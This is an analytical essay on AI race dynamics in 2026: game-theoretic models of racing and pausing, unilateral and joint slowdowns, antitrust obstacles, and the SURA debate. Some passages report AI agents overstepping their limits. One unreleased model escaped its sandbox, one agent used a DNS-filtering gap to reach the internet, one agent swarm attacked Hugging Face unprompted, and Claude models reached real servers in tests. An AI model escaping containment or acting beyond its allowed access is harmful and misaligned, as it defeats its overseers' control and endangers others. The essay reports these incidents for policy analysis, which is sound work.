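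Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's estimated doubling seems like the same one, but it covers well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns capabilities as a whole. So even with internal data, it was hard to tell whether the company had already crossed its own threshold.

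Reviewers can't publish confidential details, so rivals would have to trust the reviewers' verdict without seeing all the evidence. Anthropic, for instance, may withhold details of its training methods. Such details might persuade rivals to slow down, but rivals could also use them to go faster.

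## Whether "race" describes the structure of the outcome

A developer that reveals its methods to reassure its rivals may also help them catch up. Runners don't have this problem, because one runner's speed doesn't make the others faster. The word "race" also suggests a finish line, a single winner, and losses that fall only on the losers. AI development only partly fits this description, and where it doesn't, a step may add more or less to the danger than the word implies. A developer can still race, in the sense defined earlier, even if there is no finish line.

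### Finish line, winner, runners and losers

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that a race needs a clearly defined goal, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. They think the only plausible goal in AI is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to take control of everyone else. People who want their country to race usually assume that the first to build AGI would have this advantage, but it might instead depend on the size of the lead. If AI capability came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. The finish line would then move whenever the rivals advanced.

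Such a lead is hard to keep. Rivals can steal a model, train their own on its outputs, or sabotage the data centre it runs in. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies' security generally rates 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where only the top level would keep out a determined major state. A leader might still get far ahead if its AI systems began rapidly improving AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this would also make loss of control more likely, and that a country that lost control of its AI would not have won the race.

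Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how closely followers trail the leaders. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when closed models first reached the same scores on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months on its own index. The lag is longer for hacking skills, at six to seven months according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. That length doubles about every 5.5 months among closed models, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long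 as open ones.

A short lag doesn't prove that the leader's steps caused the follower's progress, since the follower might have made the same progress without them. Raschka notes that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lag may also be longer. But catching up is usually easier than going first, partly because a follower can learn from the leader's outputs. A leader's step therefore often raises the capability frontier now and helps bring the same capability to everyone else some months later, including people who want it without safeguards.

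A catastrophe could kill the winner of the race too. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that this makes joint restraint better even for the likely winner, but concedes that the argument weakens if the competitors play down the risk or think they can control the technology. Winning would not end the danger either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophes, including a preventive war started by a country that fears losing. Solving alignment alone would remove only one of the five, a takeover by misaligned AI, and a more powerful system could still cause that later.

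### Three ways that steps combine

*Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021) distinguishes shared problems whose outcome depends on a single actor from those whose outcome depends on some combination of actors. The economist Jack Hirshleifer identified three ways individual contributions can combine, which Varian illustrates with a walled city in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. If the city has one wall and its strength depends on everyone's total work, the sum of the contributions matters. If attackers can climb over the wall at its lowest point, only that point matters. If there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters.

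The harm from AI could combine in any of these ways. In an example with invented numbers, a leader has a capability of 10 and a follower has 8. The leader's safety work can handle a capability of 9, and the follower's only 5. The leader's capability therefore exceeds what its safety work can handle by 1 unit, and the follower's by 3. Each step adds one unit of capability and no safety.

| What sets the risk | Now | After a step by the leader | After a step by the follower |
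|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of both capabilities | 18 | 19 | 19 |
| Highest capability | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Least careful developer's excess over its safety work | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Disruption to jobs probably depends mostly on the combined contribution of all capable systems. The highest capability matters most if the danger is that people lose control of a system more powerful than any before it. In that case, progress by a developer behind the leader adds nothing directly to the danger until that developer overtakes the leader, though it may make the leader hurry. For misuse, the weakest safeguards matter most, because an attacker can choose the least protected model that is good enough for the job.

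Spillovers complicate the last row. If the follower copies the leader's step a few months later without improving its own safety work, the follower's excess rises from 3 to 4. Even a careful leader can therefore raise a risk that seems to depend only on the follower.

If the highest capability sets the risk, the developer that holds back least determines how much restraint counts. Restraint at the frontier is therefore a weakest-link good, the reverse of capability, and Varian's results for such goods are fairly encouraging. When efforts add up, the participant with the most to gain relative to its costs makes all the effort in his model, and the others free-ride. With a weakest link, nobody can free-ride, because nobody else can make up for a shortfall. Each participant matches the others, up to the level preferred by whichever participant wants the least effort. Every level from zero up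 to that one is an equilibrium, much as a stag hunt has a good and a bad equilibrium. If participants move in turn and can see what the others have done, they reach the best equilibrium.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play public goods games in turn and confirmed that they free-ride least when the lowest contribution determines the outcome and most when the highest does. Free-riding is therefore a concern for safety research, where one developer's discovery may be enough for everyone and each developer can wait for another to pay for it.

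Weakest-link cooperation is also fragile. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, found that hiding the threshold was especially damaging in weakest-link games. In an earlier version, *All It Takes Is One* (2021), uncertainty about the threshold had no effect on contributions when they were added together. But players in Barrett and Dannenberg's additive game cut their contributions by about half under uncertainty, so the effect must depend on the details of the game. Non-binding pledges helped in both kinds of game, especially weakest-link games.

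The best legal remedy differs as well. Varian shows that when efforts add up, a fine equal to the harm done to others works if it falls on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. When the outcome depends on the weakest link, making a party pay for damage isn't enough in general. A court has to set a standard of care and hold liable only those who fall below it.

### Harm without a trigger

An AI catastrophe need not happen at any particular moment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control of their future through small improvements in AI, without a sudden jump in capability or any plot by the machines. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because all these systems need human labour. In the United States, workers' pay has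 been about 60 percent of GDP for over a century.

If AI replaces workers, money no longer goes mainly to them, and they lose influence as consumers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to companies that don't. Remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. All this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

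This harm is mostly the sum of many contributions, and the contributors include every business and government that replaces people with AI. That makes it more like traffic or climate change than a contest between five companies. It has no finish line, and it is hard to say who would win. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the strongest economies may be those where citizens have the least influence.

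The no-difference argument fails even without a trigger. Human influence comes in degrees, like the fish stock in Chappell's reply to Nefsky, so each replacement can remove a little of it. There may also be points beyond which people can't regain it, and Kulveit and colleagues list finding those points as an open research question. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a related danger in which many disruptions weaken society until one critical event brings it down. That event is a trigger, but it is disastrous only because of the earlier damage, so blaming the last contributor alone would be a mistake.

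These scenarios remain speculative. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. People might also notice their loss of influence and vote to stop it while their votes still counted. Kulveit and colleagues think this would be difficult because companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. They propose tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, to see whether the process has begun.

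### What calling it a race can do

Talk of a race reflected real changes even in 2018. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) pointed to companies competing for a small pool of researchers and to China's ambitions for global leadership. But they saw danger both in an actual race and in describing AI development as one. They feared that developers would cut corners on safety and governance, and that the risk of conflict would grow.

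In the earlier stag hunt, a developer should race if it puts the chance that its rival will pace below 50 percent. Speeches about a race could lower that estimate from 60 percent to 40, and the developer should then switch to racing even though the technology and the payoffs are unchanged.

The idea of a race with China is also useful to companies. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, technology firms have promoted it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, and the investor Marc Andreessen used it to oppose safety regulation. OpenAI has used it to argue against restrictions on copyrighted material.

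Some people sincerely believe that winning would be decisive, and they could be right even if the claim is convenient. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake." In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme to build AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. If an authoritarian rival could use AGI to rule everyone else permanently, losing might be almost as bad as a catastrophe, and it would make sense to accept considerable danger to avoid losing.

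### From prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from this view and change one part at a time. The table shows what one country gets in each situation.

| Stage of the argument | Both pace | Races while rival paces | Paces while rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous than it looks | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
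| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings extra benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

They lower the payoff for a mutual race partly because speed leaves less time for safety work. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Laws and institutions also adapt slowly, and a more capable model can't do much to speed that up.

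The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. In the third, racing does as well as pacing against a rival that paces and better against one that races, so a country with any doubt that its rival will pace should still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant choice in this row, but that is true only of strict dominance. The last row is a stag hunt, in which pacing is better if the chance that the rival will pace is above one third.

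The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the last change, from 3 to 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the exact numbers, but the order matters too, and their conclusion requires joint restraint to rank above a solo race. They base this ranking on what countries could gain from shared safety research, verification and enforceable rules. They also admit that few concrete proposals for enforcement exist, so a sceptic could reasonably stop at the third row.

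They decline to say whether a country should race if its rival were certain to race regardless, because they think no country is in that position. In 2025 they didn't believe a race to AGI had started. Governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers moved freely between labs and countries, and many frontier models were open-weight. Companies still give strong models away, as Amazon did when it released Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026. A company that expected its model to bring it world dominance would be unlikely to do this, though a follower may release weights to undercut the leaders.

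### When self-interest favours a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe must be before selfish states would pause. In its model, two states compete to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all economically relevant mental work. Each chooses to race or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that hurts both equally.

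The cost of that catastrophe, *C*, is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 if both states benefit equally to 1 if the winner takes everything. The uncertainty σ (sigma) measures how much luck decides the contest, *s* is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), and *B* is (1 − *s*)/σ. For equally capable states, a mutual pause is stable when:

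*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*)) / (2(1 − *s*)) − 1

Pausing is also the better choice against a rival that races when:

*C* ≥ *sW*(e^*B* − 1) / (2(1 − *s*)) − 1

| Assumptions | A mutual pause is stable from | Pausing pays even against a racing rival from |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, little luck (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller prize (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More luck (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

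In the first row, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma if the harm from a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, and above that each would pause whatever the other did. Fudenberg and Koh found the same three zones for companies that can respond to each other.

A large lead can also produce an outcome in which only the trailing state races. Suppose one state is ahead by twice as much as its rival could gain by racing, with the other numbers as in the first row. The leader does best to pause, because it still has an 82 percent chance of winning and its win would be safe. The rival will race unless the harm from a catastrophe would be at least 3.9.

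Racing creates the danger here, so *C* doesn't cancel out as it does in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. That paper also cites a finding by Growiec and Prettner that greater existential risk makes people more impatient and less willing to invest in reducing that risk. This complicates Roussel and colleagues' hope that growing alarm will make a pause more likely. Their evidence of alarm is open letters, opinion polls and government summits, none of which shows that any government puts *C* above 1.6.

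The model's biggest weakness is how it represents a pause. If both states pause, one of them still wins and gets superintelligence with no risk. This is pacing, since a moratorium would postpone the benefits as well. Because neither state loses anything in the model when both pause, the model can't be used to test the objection that slowing down would sacrifice too much.

### Whether the present pace is about right

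Some people deny that there is a collective harm to explain. They accept that competition speeds AI up, but point out that export controls, tariffs and regulation slow it down. Those measures can also go too far, because politicians get the credit for a restriction while the whole world is harmed by the delay. Any disaster would also hurt developers, so they have a reason to be careful. The pace that suits each developer could then be close to the pace that suits everyone.

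If competition were forcing companies to go faster than they wanted, they should be lobbying for everyone to slow down. For years they mostly weren't, which supports this view. In 2026, however, the leaders of rival companies backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. This is only weak evidence against the view, since supporting a slowdown in public is much easier than slowing down. The claim that developers share the risk is also only partly true. Their executives could die in a catastrophe like anyone else, but they are only a handful of the eight billion people at risk.

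Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a stronger case for speed. He considers only the interests of people already alive, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, namely ordinary ageing and disease.

A rough calculation shows why haste might be better. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of the world's population. If a safe superintelligence would have saved them all, a year's delay must lower the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. In the earlier example, where safety research removed 5 points a year, waiting is clearly better. If it removed only half a point, waiting would cause more deaths than it prevented.

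Bostrom's models also account for the length and quality of people's lives, and he concludes that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. But his calculation leaves out future generations, and anyone who cares about them has much more to lose from extinction. His preferred strategy is often for developers to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, although *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Companies competing for customers would be tempted to skip that pause, so even if Bostrom is right about the best pace, competition may not produce it.

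### Which game fits which beliefs

| Belief about the danger | Belief about the prize | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Small compared with the benefits of speed | Any | No dilemma, because everyone prefers to go fast |
| Serious, and racing adds to it | The winner dominates everyone else | Usually a prisoner's dilemma |
| Serious, and racing adds to it | Rivals soon catch up | A stag hunt, if joint restraint beats racing alone |
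| Far worse than losing to a rival | Any | Pausing is best whatever the rival does |
| Serious, but someone will certainly create it anyway | Winning is better than losing | Racing is best, however bad the catastrophe |

De Neufville and Baum note that a race may simply bring useful AI sooner, as in the first row. A race becomes dangerous when a developer's interest in speed conflicts with everyone's interest in safety. The last row applies only if the replacement argument is correct.

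The stag hunt looks most plausible for companies. Followers are only months behind, so a lead in released models is unlikely to give anyone permanent control. Most company leaders also say they fear the danger. Automated AI research could change this by letting a leader pull away quickly. The prisoner's dilemma fits hostile governments better, especially if each thinks the other would use a lead to dominate it. A single player with that belief can be enough to start a race.

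Gradual disempowerment is harder to classify because the players are the millions of businesses and public bodies that use AI. Each gains by replacing people, while the loss of human influence is spread over everyone, which makes it a many-player prisoner's dilemma. An agreement among the frontier developers could slow the release of more capable systems, but businesses could keep replacing people with the systems they already had.

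## What one developer changes by slowing down

In the autumn of 2026, no binding agreement limited how fast frontier developers could go. A developer that wanted a slower pace could slow down alone or offer to slow down if others did. Several tried one or the other, which gives some evidence about whether one company's restraint changes anything.

### What a pause can achieve

Suppose the leading developer is one month ahead of its nearest rival and stops for three months. The frontier stays still for one month, until the rival catches up and starts moving it again. When the first developer resumes, it is two months behind its rival, and the frontier is one month behind where it would have been. A unilateral pause therefore can't directly delay the frontier by more than the developer's lead, and a pause by a developer that trails the frontier doesn't directly delay it at all.

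The delay is longer if the rival had been learning from the leader. If the rival moved at half speed without a leader to copy, it would need two months to catch up instead of one.

Amodei applies the same limit to countries. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. He also wants to keep export controls, which would lengthen that lead and give American companies more time to spend on safety.

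How rivals respond can matter much more than the direct delay. In the example of the hundred steps, a developer that takes twenty steps a year skips five by pausing for three months. If its rivals make up for three quarters of the skipped steps, the year's risk falls by 0.125 percentage points. If the other four developers pause as well, it falls by 2.5 points, twenty times as much. So a 5 percent chance that they all follow lowers expected risk by as much as the direct effect does. A 5 percent chance that the pause provokes rivals into taking twenty-five extra steps would cancel the direct effect.

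If the leader stops, rivals might follow because they would have less to lose by slowing down. An executive who already wanted to slow down would also have an answer for impatient investors. When Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access to its work, Altman said OpenAI would match it (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). That shows companies can copy restraint quickly, but hosting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up months of progress. Barrett and Dannenberg's players likewise bought only the cheap chips.

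A pause can persuade governments and the public too. A company that gives up revenue is harder to accuse of exaggerating the danger than one that only issues warnings. Pausing also frees staff and computing power for safety research, which other developers can use even if they never slow down. Amodei thinks time for this research is far more valuable now than it was in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

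The main drawback of slowing down is that the careful developer loses its lead and some of its influence. The risk could rise if a much less careful company took the lead. Amodei says that a leading company is best placed to raise its rivals' standards, though he adds in a footnote that a company can still do so from behind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) uses this concession in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* to argue that if Anthropic can improve the industry from second place, it has less reason to speed up the race by leading it.

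### The call for a joint slowdown

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, so that slowing down would be possible if it became necessary. They didn't ask their own companies to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Common knowledge helps in a stag hunt, but employees can't commit their employers to anything.

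Amodei's September essay made a more specific proposal. He gave two reasons for acting now. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps:

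1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones and verify that they comply.

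Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't limit speed. But the second step would be hard to enforce without the first, since rivals can't respond to training runs they don't know about.

The leaders who endorsed the essay agreed on less than the headlines suggested. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Altman expected progress to remain rapid, though slower than it could have been. Elon Musk, whose company is SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right" and had suggested that competitors spend a week or two testing one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis wanted an industry-funded standards body, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Musk's and Hassabis's proposals are ways of checking models, and neither specifies how much to slow development.

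Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown. He said each company already had the incentive and the ability to train its models safely, partly because it could be liable for harm. Nvidia's Jensen Huang also thought market forces were enough. If the level of danger depends on the fastest developer, one company near the frontier can undo the restraint of several others by refusing to slow down, so Meta's position matters even though it is outnumbered.

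China did not join in either, and Berkowitz saw no similar shift there. Later in September, Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Either measure could help prevent a misunderstanding, but they don't slow anyone down, and Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

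### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has both endorsed a slowdown and carried out two pauses. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August the company paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Condon dates this first pause to July. The second ran from 20 September to 1 October.

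*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, describes the incident behind the second pause. An agent that was supposed to be cut off from the internet found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within fifteen minutes. The company stopped training its newest models, evaluating them, and running them with access to tools. It said it would not restart the affected training run but would begin a new one with more alignment work. ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for programmers continued as usual.

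During the pause, OpenAI also delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's own researchers had raised concerns about it. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI wanted to balance this against the danger of unauthorised behaviour.

These were real sacrifices, but OpenAI didn't make them conditional on what rivals did. It said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It announced the September pause only on the 25th, so other companies had less than a week to respond before the pause ended. An eleven-day pause is also much shorter than the three-month lag that Raschka measured for the best open-weight model.

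Anthropic slowed some of its work that season by moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability, freezing some of its training environments and pausing non-essential training. The Beijing newspaper presents this as a response to Anthropic's own security incidents, in which Claude models had reached real servers during tests. The slowdown is therefore poor evidence that one company's pause leads another to pause, but it shows that companies can stop some training when they have their own reasons.

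### Agreements between competitors

American competition law makes the second step of Amodei's plan harder. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products could look like one. A company may generally slow down on its own, and its rivals may each decide to do the same, as long as they haven't agreed to it.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart. Eight days after Amodei's essay, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that four consumers were suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI. They built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and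 Google made illegal agreement* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the alleged harm as falling on paying subscribers.

The lawsuit could discourage cooperation even if it fails. A company's lawyers may now want the company to pause quietly, without saying what it hopes rivals will do. But in a stag hunt, a pause is most useful when rivals know about it and know what would make it last. A public offer to stop if others stop is therefore better for coordination, but it also gives a plaintiff more statements to use as evidence.

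Lawyers disagree about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says companies already have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether existing law could separate genuine safety cooperation from collusion or whether such cooperation needed special protection. Sharing test results or security methods seems much easier to defend than agreeing on how fast to improve a product, but an agreement on speed is what would solve the incentive problem.

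AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", a business term for creating barriers that keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

Others shared the administration's suspicion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but insisted that a handful of companies must not control it. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, their calls for a slowdown were a bid for regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules written for its own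 benefit.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) answers the charge that AI companies warn about AI's dangers in bad faith. He argues that many of the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect, and that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10 percent or more.

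That convincingly answers the claim that the danger was invented for marketing. It is a weaker defence of any particular agreement, because people who sincerely fear a catastrophe can still write rules that suit them. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, companies gain from being forced to slow down even though the danger is real.

Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends mostly on its form. A cap on the most capable systems holds back the leaders and lets followers close the gap, which is what opponents of unilateral pauses fear. Expensive mandatory tests could keep newcomers out, because large companies can afford them more easily. An agreement between the leaders to delay new products could leave customers paying higher prices for worse products. A rule that applied only near the frontier, with an independent body in charge, would avoid most of these problems, but it would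 be harder for the companies to negotiate among themselves.

### The dispute over stopping alone

A joint slowdown is legally risky and the federal government is unwilling to impose one, so a developer that thinks the race is too dangerous has to decide alone what to do. One view is that it should stop. In autumn 2026 Alexander named this view SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and argued against it in a post called *Against SURA*. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition, which is that companies, employees and countries that take alignment seriously should stop regardless of what others do, with no plan for what happens if the race continues.

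Alexander would prefer a global pause (his "Plan A") to a race, but he thinks a pause will probably not happen. He therefore wants to protect the chances of Plan C, his name for the alternatives. In its main version, safety-minded companies build up a lead and pause among themselves when AI is about to become truly dangerous. They use the lead to make a system safe, then release it just before less careful rivals catch up. A company that stops now would no longer have a lead to use in this way.

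Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that Alexander argues against a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a frontier company announces that it has stopped training more capable models, and perhaps smaller capability research too. It moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. The company starts the pause unilaterally but resumes training if others don't follow.

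The plan has a practical advantage over a negotiated pause because the company can define "stopping" in terms of its own teams and projects. Irving also doubts that companies would find it easier to promise a conditional pause than to start one. To keep such a promise, they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what rivals were doing, which companies seldom do. His own plan partly shares this problem, since someone has to judge whether the others have followed. A fixed end date would help. For example, a company could say that it will resume after three months unless certain rivals have announced their own pause and let evaluators check it.

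Part of the dispute is about facts. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) supports Alexander because he thinks AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years. He argues that a misaligned system could not survive without robots to keep its machines running, and that training takes too many resources for a program to improve itself overnight. If he is right, a pause now would waste the safest companies' lead. The company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of it.

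Decker is closer to Amodei than he may sound. He accepts that AI can already cause enormous economic damage by hacking, and Amodei's example of what could happen within a year was also a hacking disaster, not extinction. But Decker's three years would be safe to spend racing only if people could recognise the danger before it arrived and slow down in time, which a hidden threshold makes much harder.

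The value of the lead is another factual question that both sides could try to estimate. Suppose that, by racing, the careful companies widen their lead from three months to six but bring dangerous AI forward by a year. They gain three months of safety work on nearly dangerous systems and lose twelve months of work on weaker ones. Racing is therefore worthwhile only if a month of safety work at the end is worth more than four months now. Amodei's remark about bacteria suggests that late research can be much more valuable. But he also calls today's models an almost endless "gold mine" for alignment research, which makes the earlier months worth more than they used to be.

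The disagreements about strategy would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecast. Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A may well fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point, but he disagrees that efforts towards Plan A generally damage Plan C. He thinks an extreme campaign to make every careful developer quit might damage it, but he expects reasonable calls to stop would probably help both plans. He admits that the direction of the effect is unclear. Alexander wants to keep the safety-minded companies strong in case politics fails. His critics think the strength of these companies is one reason politics might fail, because nobody else will believe AI is dangerous while the people most worried about it keep building it.

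Decker also argues that companies won't listen to campaigners who seem opposed to AI under any conditions. He thinks nobody will ever know for certain that alignment has worked, so a "pause" until then would never end. This is a good objection to a pause without an end date, but not to Irving's, which ends even if alignment remains unsolved. Decker himself concludes that people will have to settle for solving communication, and by analogy alignment, well enough.

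The ethical disagreement is about whether a good aim and a better safety record can justify building something that might kill everyone. Mowshowitz thinks that anyone doing so needs an exceptionally good reason. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) because he thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. Every developer can believe that it is the careful one. If they all follow Plan C, that belief gives each of them a reason to race, although it was supposed to make the race safer.

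Alexander replied that failing to reach a fair bargain doesn't oblige the better side to surrender. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or ask one country to destroy its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace (2026) quotes these comparisons in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* and offers others. If a drug cartel in Mexico plans to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens plans to overthrow it first to stop the cartel, the government should presumably arrest both.

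Alexander's comparisons leave out two features of AI development. A leading developer's progress can help its rivals, whereas Ukraine's army doesn't make Russia's stronger by fighting well. A developer that pauses also keeps its models and can start training again, but a country that disarms loses its weapons. Surrender is a better comparison for a company that closes down than for one that stops for three months. Pace's comparison has the opposite weakness, because it assumes that some government can stop both sides. If one could, hardly anyone in this dispute would recommend Plan C.

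### Whether employees should quit

Under the strongest version of SURA, every employee who fears a catastrophe should resign, including those who work on safety. Pace argues for resigning with another comparison, in which a company that used to work on AI safety starts building a doomsday device like its competitor's. The company justifies this by saying that its own staff are more upstanding and slightly better at safety. Pace asks whether an employee should stay, or leave and condemn both companies.

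The replacement argument is usually stronger for an employee whose work makes models more capable than it is for a company. A frontier developer can hire somebody else, so it may lose only some time and whatever skill the replacement lacks. That loss can be large if the employee is a rare specialist. Even an employee who is sure of being replaced may not want to take part, like the chemist George in Williams's story. An alignment researcher has a different problem, because a less committed successor could make the company's models more dangerous.

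Resignations can also inform people outside the company. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that after resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers, Altman used a staff meeting to raise the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies. The resignations were at least part of the pressure, but they may not have been decisive, because security failures had come to light at the same time.

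Employees who stay have influence as well. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers objected, and they could not have objected as easily from outside. An employee deciding whether to leave might ask whether the company has ever delayed anything because of its staff's concerns, and whether they would be free to speak publicly if it stopped listening. A rule that employees should always quit would remove the people best placed to object, and a rule that they should always stay would make their objections easy to ignore. Decker thinks that treating work at an AI company as indecent also makes the companies less willing to listen to critics. That may be true of their executives, but companies find it harder to ignore employees who know they could leave.

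### What was in force in December 2026

In his November essay, Amodei still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He proposed a law with five parts. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how far AI could automate its own improvement and regulate the pace of frontier development as a whole. States could still go further, and companies would remain liable for harm caused by carelessness. Mowshowitz supported both conditions.

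Unlike the companies' own promises, such a law could bind a developer that didn't want to slow down. In early December it was still a proposal, and the measures in place were much weaker.

| Measure | Effect on speed | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause | Stopped its most advanced training for eleven days | OpenAI, which ended it on 1 October |
| Embedded evaluators, promised by Anthropic and OpenAI | None directly | Each company |
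| White House accord | None directly | Any company that signed |
| Anthropic's pause on general release | Delays release, not development | Anthropic |

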